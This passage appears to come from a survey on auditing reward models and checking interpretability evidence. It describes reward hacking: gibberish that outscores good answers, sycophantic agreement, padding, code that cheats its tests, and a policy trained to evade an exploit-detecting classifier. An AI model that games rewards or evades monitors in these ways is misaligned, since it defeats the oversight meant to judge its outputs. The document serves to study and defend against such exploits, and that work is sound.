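The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the study could have missed a small advantage for either kind of image. The squares also had a fixed size, so a square that covered a dog's eye covered the fur around it too. The task may therefore be too coarse to show the benefit of knowing exactly which feature matters. Still, if synthetic images made causes much clearer than photographs do, they should have shown some advantage here.

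### Larger and more robust networks

GoogLeNet is an old and fairly small network, so the ranking might not hold for others. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. Photographs beat synthetic images on every network tested with both. The study used only photographs for vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% throughout, and larger networks and larger training sets didn't raise it.

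One network had been trained to be robust to the tiny pixel changes that fill the result of an ordinary search with static, so its synthetic images should be clearer. People were substantially more accurate with these images than with synthetic images from the ordinary version of the same network, and more accurate than with those from any other network except GoogLeNet. Photographs were still far more helpful than the synthetic images.

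The 2023 study also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Participants had been choosing between photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs from around the 99th percentile instead, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with photographic references. The units' activity tapered off smoothly across images, with no separate cluster at the top, so the new photographs probably weren't activating the units for an entirely different reason.

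The 92% from the first study therefore shows that people can tell one extreme from the other, but not that they can rank ordinary inputs. A reward model ordinarily compares two reasonable answers to the same prompt, and their scores may be close. An auditor who can recognise only the best and worst answers in a pool may do little better than guessing which of the two scores higher.

### The advantage of testing on photographs

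The main objection to these studies is that participants always made predictions about photographs. Reference photographs look like the photographs in the question, so a participant can match colours and objects without knowing what the unit responds to. The studies also didn't test predictions about the strange inputs an optimiser might find. Someone who has seen the toy reward's synthetic optimum may suspect that the odd string matters, but that wouldn't help them in a test built from real responses.

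Borowski and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. They add that advocates of synthetic images often see it as a strength that the search isn't limited to natural images, because it can then isolate what a unit responds to. If so, people who have seen the isolated feature should recognise it in a photograph, but they did so less well than people who had seen other photographs. The reply is convincing for claims about ordinary inputs, but it doesn't address what the highest-scoring possible input contains or what training against the score would produce.

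*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a possible reason for the photographs' advantage. It found that, for most of its layers, GoogLeNet processes synthetic images of its final-layer units along very different paths from photographs.

An automated version of the task gives some idea of how far matching can go. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that compares images. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating photographs in the question, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the two sets of references. The program computes s(q, E), the average visual similarity between an image q and the images in a set E, and then

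Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

P(correct choice) = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where α sets how confident the program is. If q⁺ looks more like the strong references and q⁻ more like the weak ones, the probability is above 50%. The similarity measure comes from a model fitted to human judgements of which images look alike, and uses no information about how the unit works.

The program's results, averaged over 20 trials per unit, had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy across units. Chance variation in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Across networks, the correlation was 0.98 with photographs as references and 0.95 with synthetic images. The program also predicted which untested units would be the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two networks, and 236 new participants did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones.

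The program needs no paid participants, so the researchers could use it to assess more than 70 million units in 835 networks. But its success also supports the objection about matching. If visual similarity alone predicts which units people find easy, people may be succeeding by comparing pictures without working out what the unit detects, though the correlation doesn't prove this. Matching works well for predicting scores on inputs that resemble the references, but it doesn't help an auditor with inputs that resemble none of them.

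### Guessing by elimination

Participants can also use the weakly activating references to rule out a photograph. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the weakly activating references didn't help, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

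The benefit differs between networks, so it can distort comparisons between them. The 2023 study found ResNet-50 easier to predict than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline. Elimination can't fully explain why photographs help more than synthetic images, because photographs also helped more in Borowski and colleagues' trials without weakly activating references, where participants couldn't use elimination.

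Colin and colleagues propose two tasks, in which participants either click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active or describe the feature in words. Neither task offers a choice between images. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps together, so the study doesn't compare these kinds of evidence. It does show that confidence doesn't reliably indicate understanding. Of the six networks tested, confidence in the descriptions was highest for DINOv2, but DINOv2 ranked last for locating features and for agreement between different people's descriptions.

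### Newer ways of making images

The mismatch between confidence and understanding matters because some tests of newer visualisation methods rely on ratings. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single highest-scoring image is often untypical of what activates a feature, and that the top images in a dataset can change with small shifts in the cut-off. They instead draw images from

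q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image under an image generator, s(x) is the feature's activity, and β sets how strongly high activity counts. The formula has the same form as the one for a language model after training against a reward, although here a larger β means more weight on the score.

For 100 features, four people rated how clearly a set of these images shared a meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO, an earlier method that keeps the strength of coarse and fine patterns at levels typical of photographs. Two AI raters also preferred the new images. But the raters didn't predict any scores, and they didn't rate real photographs for comparison. Images can share a clear meaning and still mislead people about how the feature will respond to a new image.

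*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used a prediction task to test a method that generates images whose internal activity in the network is distributed similarly to that of real images. In tests on nine units inside a ResNet-50, 42 people predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph. They were right 95% of the time with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those from the method in *Feature Visualization*. All three figures are far above the 67% in the 2021 study, but the units and test photographs were different, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the new method.

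VITAL's evaluation reports no results with photographs as references. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced MACO, also compared synthetic images only with each other and with no images, using 191 participants. These comparisons can identify the best synthetic method, but they don't test whether it helps people more than photographs, the simple baseline that won in the earlier studies. Even if VITAL beat photographs, the result would be hard to interpret, because its images for a unit inside the network are based on real image patches that strongly activate that unit, and may help people by showing what is in those patches.

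### Descriptions of features in language models

For text, language models usually both write the descriptions and make the predictions, as in the study by Paulo and colleagues. In an older version of the test, called simulation, the predicting model estimates a feature's activity on new texts from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Paulo and colleagues made scoring about 150 times cheaper by using open models and asking only which texts activate the feature.

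Structural shortcuts in the evaluation data could inflate scores on these tests too, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes. It would help to run a control like Colin and colleagues', giving the predicting model a description of an unrelated feature and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared feature descriptions based on three kinds of evidence. The usual evidence is the texts that activate a feature most. The other two kinds concern the feature's effect on the model's output: the words that the feature promotes according to the model's weights, and the words whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature.

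The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote text, then did the same with two random features. A judge had to use the description to pick out which of the three sets of texts came from the described feature, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

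Descriptions based on top-activating text did better on the input test. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed for 86% of features, compared with 71% and 74% for the two output-based kinds. The output-based descriptions did better on the output test. The gaps were often large, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

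One feature shows why the combination helps. The texts that activated it most were about competition in business and finance, while amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars. Neither fact alone would have suggested this. In the 2021 study, mixing photographs with synthetic images brought no such gain, perhaps because both kinds of image show what activates a unit.

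Top-scoring text was good evidence about which other texts would activate a feature but weaker evidence about the effects of changing the feature, which gives auditors reason to be careful about what they infer from such text. The study didn't test synthetic text, so it doesn't show whether optimised prompts like those of Thompson and colleagues would lead to better predictions than real text.

### Testing people on a reward model

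No published study appears to have tested how well people can predict a neural reward model's scores after seeing its top-scoring responses or synthetic optima. The closest precedents are in robotics. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviews experiments on how well people understand the rewards of robots and game-playing programs. Some of these experiments only asked participants how helpful the explanations were, and the review concludes that there was no comprehensive way to assess such understanding.

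Automated tests on reward models are closer in subject but don't involve people. He et al. check whether an explanation correctly predicts which of two responses a reward model prefers, but their system writes the explanation for that same pair. This tests whether the explanation fits the choice more than whether it applies to other responses. ARGO's rubrics are tested on new pairs, which is harder, but their 76% agreement with the reward model would be more informative if compared with the same judge's agreement without a rubric.

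A test with people would need that baseline even more, because participants who have seen no evidence can choose the response they like better. On pairs like InstructGPT's, that might be right about 70% of the time, since its reward models matched new labellers' choices about that often. In the first test with photographs, by contrast, participants with no references scored close to 50%. Evidence could improve little on 70% unless the test included many pairs where the reward model gives the higher score to the response most people like less, such as the toy example's long, rambling answer that beats a short, excellent one.

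The choice of pairs would also affect which kind of evidence helps more. Ordinary responses would favour participants who had seen exemplars, as photographs did in the image studies. A second set of pairs could come from a language model trained against the reward, since over-optimisation would produce such responses. If these responses contained something like the toy's odd string, only participants who had seen the synthetic optimum would have a reason to expect it to raise the score, though they might also expect it to affect the score in cases where it doesn't.

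## Telling a learned preference from an artefact of unusual inputs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that an auditor can know exactly which input scores highest and still be unable to predict the scores of ordinary inputs. They also found that GoogLeNet processes synthetic images along different paths from photographs. A synthetic optimum therefore needs testing before anyone describes it as a preference.

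### What the extremes leave open

Suppose x is the share of a response's sentences that praise the user, and two reward models score responses to one prompt as follows:

A(x) = 10x⁴

B(x) = 10 − 10(1 − x)⁴

| Share of praise (x) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Score from B | 0 | 6.84 | 9.38 | 9.96 | 10 |

Both models give 0 to a response without praise and 10 to a response made up entirely of praise, so a search would find the same optimum and the same minimum for each. The models differ everywhere between those extremes. If a quarter of the sentences are praise, A's score is still close to 0, while B's is more than two-thirds of its maximum.

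An auditor who knows only the extremes can predict 5 for every response and never be wrong by more than 5. By the theorem, no method of predicting scores from the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method there is a function with those extremes that makes some prediction wrong by at least half the range. A and B come close to this limit. At x = 0.5 they are 8.75 points apart, so any single prediction misses one of them by at least 4.37. A puts that response near the bottom of the range and B puts it near the top, so the extremes don't even show which end it is nearer.

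The result covers functions that only rise, like A and B, and neural networks, including those trained in the usual way by minimising an average loss. For convex functions, whose curves never bend downwards, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. The extremes reveal the whole function only if it is constant or a straight line with a single input. Knowing that the score changes slowly enough between similar inputs would also help, but auditors rarely know this about a network.

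This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces such misleading networks. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw synthetic images predicted GoogLeNet's units better than chance, so many of those units must behave roughly as people expect, but the images alone don't show which ones. Weak evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to predict. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, people's predictions tended to be more accurate when the gradient changed direction less in the first steps of a search, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of that change and accuracy. But a second measure of simplicity, how far the search strayed from a straight line overall, had no clear relation to accuracy.

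The argument also applies to a list of top-scoring real examples, because many functions could share the same top ten. In both cases, the remedy is to score inputs between the extremes. One response with x = 0.5 is enough to tell A from B, and anyone who can run the model can score it in seconds. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly recommend using synthetic images to explore what a network might be doing, but not to confirm it.

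### Whether the network processes an optimum like a real input

An optimum is better evidence about ordinary inputs if the network processes both in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this holds for GoogLeNet's class scores. They picked ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and recorded the activity of every unit in each layer. They compared pairs of images by the rank correlation of their unit activity, which is high if the same units respond most strongly to both.

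They then placed the synthetic images on a scale between two reference points:

similarity = (s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, s_different is the average for photographs of different classes, and s_synthetic is the average between a class's synthetic images and its photographs. If these were 0.60, 0.20 and 0.24, the similarity would be 0.04 / 0.40, or 0.1. Synthetic images that depict their class well should have a similarity near 1.

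The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. In the layers where it was close to 0, the activations for a synthetic cat image resembled those for a cat photograph no more than the activations for a pizza photograph did. A mismatch in the earliest layers might not matter, because they respond to edges and textures, which can differ between two good pictures of a cat. But middle layers respond to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should share those with photographs of cats.

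The synthetic images might fail this check only because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with photographs from NINCO, whose objects belong to none of the classes GoogLeNet learned. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar object still produced much more similar activity than a synthetic image and a photograph of the same familiar class. Ordinary unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result.

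An image could pass the check and still mislead people about what the unit responds to. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the synthetic image for a unit that responds only to grass could be a realistic picture of a cow in a field. Someone who controls the network can also alter it so that its synthetic images show something unrelated, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet barely changes (from 69.1% to 68.7%).

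Newer methods produce images that are closer to photographs in these respects. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of the images made with their method, VITAL, but to only 21% of those made with the method in *Feature Visualization*, even though the older method's search had maximised that class's logit. When they mapped the network's activity near its output for five breeds of dog, VITAL's images landed among the photographs of the right breed, while the older method's images gathered at one point far from any photograph. However, VITAL's search optimises for activity similar to that produced by photographs, so this similarity is weak evidence that the image shows what the network uses.

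### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Searches on language reward models can end much further from ordinary inputs. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce increasingly high-scoring responses, without requiring them to be readable. The search needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients.

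They ran two versions of the search and tested each on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt:

| Response | Average score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, first version | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second version | 43.78 | 100% |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |

For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a string of repeated programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages scored 43.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies people would choose the story only about once in 500,000 comparisons.

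The low scores of random tokens rule out the simplest explanation, that the model gives high scores to anything unlike its training data. The random sequences were 2,048 tokens long, the maximum length for the gibberish, so length alone doesn't explain the high scores either. Garbling the language model's output wasn't enough to produce high scores. In the second version of the search, the responses averaged −18.15 before any training, lower than random tokens. The high scores depend on particular patterns that the search had to find.

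The same thing happened with a second reward model from the same series, built on Qwen. Gibberish scored an average of 16.86 and 14.81 in the two versions of the search, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers and −7.94 for random tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also cut the gibberish from the first version of the search to lengths 256 tokens apart and scored each piece. The shortest pieces averaged below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, still well below GPT-5's, but jumped to more than 30 at the full 2,048. If the model simply favoured one of the repeated fragments, the score should have been high much earlier or risen steadily as the fragment recurred.

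The researchers suggest that the effect depends on length. But cutting a response also changes its ending, and the pattern that raises the score may be in the last 256 tokens. Scoring those tokens by themselves, or cutting from the beginning instead, would help separate the two explanations. It's also unsurprising that partial responses score poorly, because the search optimised only the scores of complete responses.

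### A preference or a flaw?

This result may mean that the reward model doesn't value anything in the gibberish. People never compared such texts, so their choices did little to fix the scores of those texts. The gibberish's score would then be like that of the odd string in the toy reward, which got its 30 points from the starting value of a weight. The absurd odds against GPT-5's story also fit this reading, because we have no reason to trust the Bradley–Terry formula for text so far from the training data.

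On the other reading, the flaw is real because training a chatbot maximises this score, and the training procedure doesn't distinguish scores determined by people's choices from accidental ones. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls such spuriously high rewards "reward delusions" and notes that an agent can end up exploiting them when they exceed every reward for familiar behaviour.

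An experiment in that study shows how such errors can stay hidden. In a small simulated environment, the researchers compared the original agents, trained while the reward model was still learning, with new agents trained later on the finished reward. Combining the output of five reward networks instead of using one made little difference to the original agents. New agents trained on a single network could fail, but every new agent trained on the combined output did at least as well as the original one. The spurious rewards tended to be lower in the combined output because five networks are less likely to make the same large error in the same place.

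Repairing such flaws can also help real training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for poor responses with high scores and added about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected responses. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual.

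The gibberish is strong evidence that the reward model gives very high scores to some text that should score low, but it is no evidence that repetition or programming terms raise the score of an ordinary answer. It also doesn't show whether a chatbot in training would learn to produce such text, especially since Zhang and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. An audit should therefore report the gibberish as a fault in the score and keep the word "preference" for features that also raise the scores of ordinary responses.

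### Six tests for a synthetic optimum

Passing a test in the table below is consistent with a learned preference, while failing one suggests an artefact. Passing a single test is not enough to show a learned preference, since the gibberish easily passes the first one.

| Test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Random inputs score much lower, so something specific to the optimum raises its score | Random inputs score about as high, so the optimum's content explains little |
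| Several restarts | Separate searches find the same feature, so it probably belongs to the score | Each search finds something different, so the details probably come from the search |
| Shortening | A small part keeps most of the gain, and the auditor can test that part separately | The gain needs nearly the whole input, so no simple feature explains it |
| Paraphrase into ordinary text | Normal text with the same content also scores high | The gain depended on the unusual form |
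| Transfer to other reward models | The models share either a preference or a mistake | The gain probably comes from an accident in one model |
| Internal activity | The model processes the optimum much like ordinary high-scoring inputs | Ordinary inputs probably get their high scores in some other way |

A random baseline should match the optimum in as many ways as possible. The gibberish optimum repeats the same fragments many times, whereas tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary seldom repeat. The published baseline therefore can't rule out that this reward model scores any long, repetitive text highly. Shuffling the optimum's tokens would keep the vocabulary and length but destroy the order. Repeating randomly chosen fragments equally often would test the effect of repetition. For an image, the auditor could keep the colours and the strength of coarse and fine patterns but scramble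 their positions.

Restarts have to be independent. In the second version of the search, the eight pieces of gibberish for each prompt all came from one trained language model, so they count as one search even though they scored within about two points of each other on average. An auditor would need to train the language model again from a different random seed and check whether the same patterns return. Changing the prior or the starting text also helps, since a feature can recur just because every run used the same fluency term. The features that recur are the ones to test further, as with the long strings that Christian and colleagues found from different starting texts. If a pattern doesn't recur, that is only weak evidence that it is an artefact, because a score can have several genuine kinds of optimum.

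To shorten an optimum, the auditor can try deleting each part separately, keep the version whose score falls least, and repeat. In the toy reward, removing the odd string from the 2,000-word optimum lowers the score by 30 points, and cutting the rest to 400 words lowers it by another 16. Nikulkov found that reward models often score unfinished responses unreliably, so removing whole sentences and keeping the ending is safer than cutting a response off partway. For images, the auditor can cover or blur one region at a time.

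A feature can pass the shortening test without being a preference. The toy's string passes perfectly because it raises the score even on its own. But if someone rewrites the optimum as a normal answer that keeps only its meaning, the string disappears and so do its points. The gibberish has no meaning to paraphrase. For an optimum such as the string that begins "Ultimate answer & undervalued", a person or a language model could write a short paragraph of emphatic praise and compare its score with that of an equally fluent paragraph without the praise. The second paragraph is needed because rewriting gibberish as prose can raise the score just by making it readable.

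For images, the equivalent test is whether the feature also raises the score in real photographs. The bird feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues studied pass this test because they raise the hummingbird score in ordinary photographs as well as in synthetic images.

### Scoring the optimum with other reward models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons should agree where those comparisons determined the score, but may disagree elsewhere. Suppose we train the toy reward three times, with the weight on the odd string starting at 30, 0 and −30. The three models score the original optimum at 52, 22 and −8. This wide spread suggests that the data didn't determine the string's value.

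Bukharin and colleagues built a search around such disagreements. They adjusted the scores of two reward models to the same average and spread, then trained a language model to maximise

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

with the condition that R₁, the score from the model under test, stays above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt. They set λ between 8 and 12, so the search mostly looks for responses that the second model scores very low and the first still scores above average. An equal weighting worked much worse, with a success rate of 16% against 93% for the full method on the same prompts. Searching for disagreement alone can turn up responses that both models score highly, but by different amounts.

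The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. The first gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human judges, who didn't know which method had produced each response, preferred an ordinary response to the one from the search in 100% of pairs for the first model, 83% for the second and 79% for the third. In these cases, a very low score from another reward model usually meant that the model being tested was wrong.

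Small disagreements are much less informative. In a test that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and quality among ordinary responses. Among responses from their search, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement can therefore help identify an artefact, but it is of little use for judging which of two ordinary responses is better.

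They also tested whether responses that fooled one model fooled the others, and found weak transfer in one case and none between the two models from Nvidia's Nemotron series. This suggests that the weaknesses are specific to each model, but the search partly ensured that result. When attacking the larger Nemotron model, the search used the smaller one as the second model and looked for responses that the smaller one scored low. A fairer test would use a reward model that wasn't used in the search. The gibberish experiments don't settle whether weaknesses transfer either, because Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for each reward model.

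A failure to transfer also means little if the two models seldom agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two reward models from different families and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts like these, a low score from the other model would be unsurprising for any response. The auditor should first measure how well the models agree on ordinary responses to the same prompts, using rankings or adjusted scores because the models' raw scores have different offsets.

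Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. The three toy models score the string differently, but all of them give a 2,000-word answer 20 points for its length, because they learned the same slope from answers of up to 400 words and extended it in the same way. If people dislike 2,000-word answers, all three models are wrong, and comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

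Afrin and Shihab prove that this is a general limit. Write each model's error on a response as

e_j = c + u_j

where c is an error that all the models share and u_j is the error of model j alone. When the errors are independent and J models contribute, the two quantities of interest are

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

variance of the average model's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

The shared error doesn't appear in the first line. With four models and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.75 whether Var(c) is 0 or 100, but the variance of the average error is 0.25 in the first case and 100.25 in the second. Analysing the scores differently can't fix this, because if every model overrates a response by five points, its scores are identical to those accurate models would give a response that really is five points better. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence,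 such as human judgement or, for mathematics, a check of the answer.

Reward models often share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that for many of the flaws that training exploited, every model in an ensemble made the same error. Ensembles were more varied when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in later training, but not enough to eliminate shared errors. When Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models, the errors overlapped so much that the four were equivalent to about one and a half independent models.

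How the auditor obtains the other models therefore matters. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe a way to build an ensemble from a single pretrained language model. They copied the model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on its own random half of the comparisons. The copies share the same pretraining, so they may also share its mistakes. According to Afrin and Shihab, the disagreement within this ensemble was only weakly related to its errors. A pass is more convincing when the models have different base models and different preference data. People may still disagree with the models, so the auditor should also show them some of the responses.

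### Comparing internal activity

The last test adapts the similarity check from image classifiers to reward models. One reference point could be how similarly the model processes two high-scoring real responses to the same prompt, and the other how similarly it processes a high-scoring and a low-scoring response. If a synthetic optimum's similarity to high-scoring real responses is close to the second reference point, the optimum gets its score in a different way from those responses.

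In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) show that a reward model's internal activity can reveal exploits that its score does not. They trained a language model to exploit a fixed reward model, and a small classifier to detect the exploits. The classifier uses the reward model's activity just before the final score to estimate whether a response is genuinely good. The exploits were agreeing with a user's mistakes, padding answers, and writing code that cheats its tests.

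The comparison used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model. The average score was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The classifier's average confidence that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, separated them less well, averaging 0.78 and 0.34. So the reward model's activity contained information about the exploits that its final score did not reflect.

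A simple measure of similarity worked much less well than a trained classifier. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues took the direction in the model's activity that leads from the rejected response to the preferred one, and measured how closely other responses followed it. This measure ranked a genuine response above an exploit 64% of the time, compared with 82% for the classifier and 50% for guessing. On test cases chosen so that the direction was misleading, the simple measure fell to 43% and the classifier only to 79%. An auditor who relies on a similarity score without training a classifier should therefore expect many mistakes, and first check that the score separates known exploits from good responses.

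A trained classifier is also limited because it learns from flaws someone has already found. When trained on either padding or agreement with users' mistakes, it could detect the other about 75% to 77% of the time. Transfer to or from cheating code was much weaker, at 55% to 62%. The search penalised responses that strayed too far from natural language, so none of the exploits was gibberish, and the classifier might not recognise gibberish at all.

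The test is also less useful once a search can take it into account. Beigi and colleagues rewarded their language model for evading the classifier, and had to keep retraining the classifier on the responses that got past it. An auditor who penalises unusual activity to get more natural optima has the same problem as with VITAL's images, and needs to judge the results by a test the search didn't use.

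## Settling disagreements by changing one feature at a time

When the exemplars and the synthetic optimum suggest different preferences, an auditor usually learns more by changing only the disputed feature of an ordinary response and scoring it again than by collecting more exemplars or optima, which rarely settles the question. The best edit to start with depends on how the exemplars and the optimum disagree.

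| What the auditor sees | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum has a feature that the exemplars lack | The score rewards something the pool doesn't contain, or the feature matters only in strange inputs | Add the feature to ordinary responses |
| The exemplars share a feature that the optimum lacks | The feature only accompanies whatever raises the score, or it does raise the score but other features raise it more at the extreme | Remove the feature from exemplars, and add it to low-scoring responses |
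| Both have the feature | The feature probably raises the score, but the prior may have put it into the optimum | Add and remove the feature, and repeat the search with a different prior |
| The exemplars have a feature and the optimum has its opposite | The effect changes direction with the amount of the feature or the kind of prompt, or features that occur together make the pool misleading | Edit the feature in several amounts and for several kinds of prompt |

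The toy reward can produce the first two patterns at once. Its optimum contains the odd string, which no exemplar has. If adding the string made a response incoherent, the search would still add it, because the string adds 30 points and quality adds at most 2. The exemplars would then be good answers and the optimum would be nonsense, even though quality does raise the score.

Agreement between synthetic optima and top-scoring real examples isn't conclusive either, because an image generator used as the prior may draw the same incidental objects, such as bird feeders, that are common in the top-scoring real images.

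### Adding a feature and taking it away

In a controlled edit, the auditor adds the feature to a low-scoring response that lacks it, removes it from a high-scoring response that has it, and changes nothing else. The reward model scores both edited responses with their original prompts, so the arbitrary offset C(x) cancels when each score is compared with the one before the edit. If the feature raises the score, the first response should score higher than before and the second lower.

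Editing in only one direction can miss a large effect. Reward models A and B, described earlier, both give 0 to a response without praise and 10 to one made up entirely of praise, but they differ in between. If an auditor turns a quarter of the sentences in a praise-free response into praise, A's score rises by 0.04 and B's by 6.84. If the auditor instead removes a quarter of the praise from an all-praise response, A's score falls by 6.84 and B's by 0.04. An auditor who only added praise would conclude that A hardly responds to it, and one who only removed praise would conclude the same about B.

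Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore define separate averages for the two directions:

effect of adding = average of r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y), over responses that lack it

effect of removing = average of r(x, y) − r(x, y without the feature), over responses that have it

The two effects have been found to differ substantially in some real reward models, and which one matters more depends on the question. For example, an auditor who worries that a chatbot will start flattering users needs to know how adding flattery to the chatbot's current answers would change the reward.

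If a feature appears in a synthetic optimum but in no real response, the auditor can test it on real responses only by adding it. The auditor can also remove it from the optimum, but that measures its effect only in the region where the search ended. Covering part of a photograph removes a feature crudely, because the cover also hides whatever surrounds the feature.

A controlled edit shows what changes the score, but not whether people would want it to. Adding the toy reward's odd string would raise the score and removing it would lower the score, although no labeller ever saw the string.

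### Rewriting twice

A program can insert asterisks or delete a sentence, but changing an answer's tone or complexity usually takes a language model, which tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews by changing whether a review starts with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect. They added spelling mistakes to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to start with a consonant.

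In one example, 30% of the words in the original review had mistakes, and it scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, and the rewrite scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling without being asked, so comparing these scores makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct result that starting with a vowel has no effect.

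This is the whole method. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For a response that starts with the feature, the estimate is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

and for a response that starts without it,

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The comparison leaves out the original response. Reber and colleagues repeated the test with more and more spelling mistakes in the reviews that started with a vowel. The estimate from a single rewrite and a plain comparison of average scores both moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

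The correction can change what an auditor concludes about length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, with the scores that a reward model called ArmoRM gave to each original and its two rewrites. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019 on a scale where most of these answers score between 0.08 and 0.17. Between the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in five cases and the shorter in three, and the average difference is 0.002 in favor of the longer. One of those three cases is a short answer about wrapping things in aluminium foil, which contained the typo "form" for "from". GPT-4o corrected the typo while lengthening the answer, and the score rose by 0.017. Shortening the corrected answer raised the score by another 0.009.

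Eight answers are too few to prove much, but the full results show the same pattern. Across several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. One of these models was developed to reduce another model's biases, including its bias toward long answers, and double rewriting suggests a smaller improvement than the comparison of averages does. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from the way people measure it. More recently, *One Bias After Another* tested five strong reward models and found that length bias persists, so an auditor has to measure it for the model in question.

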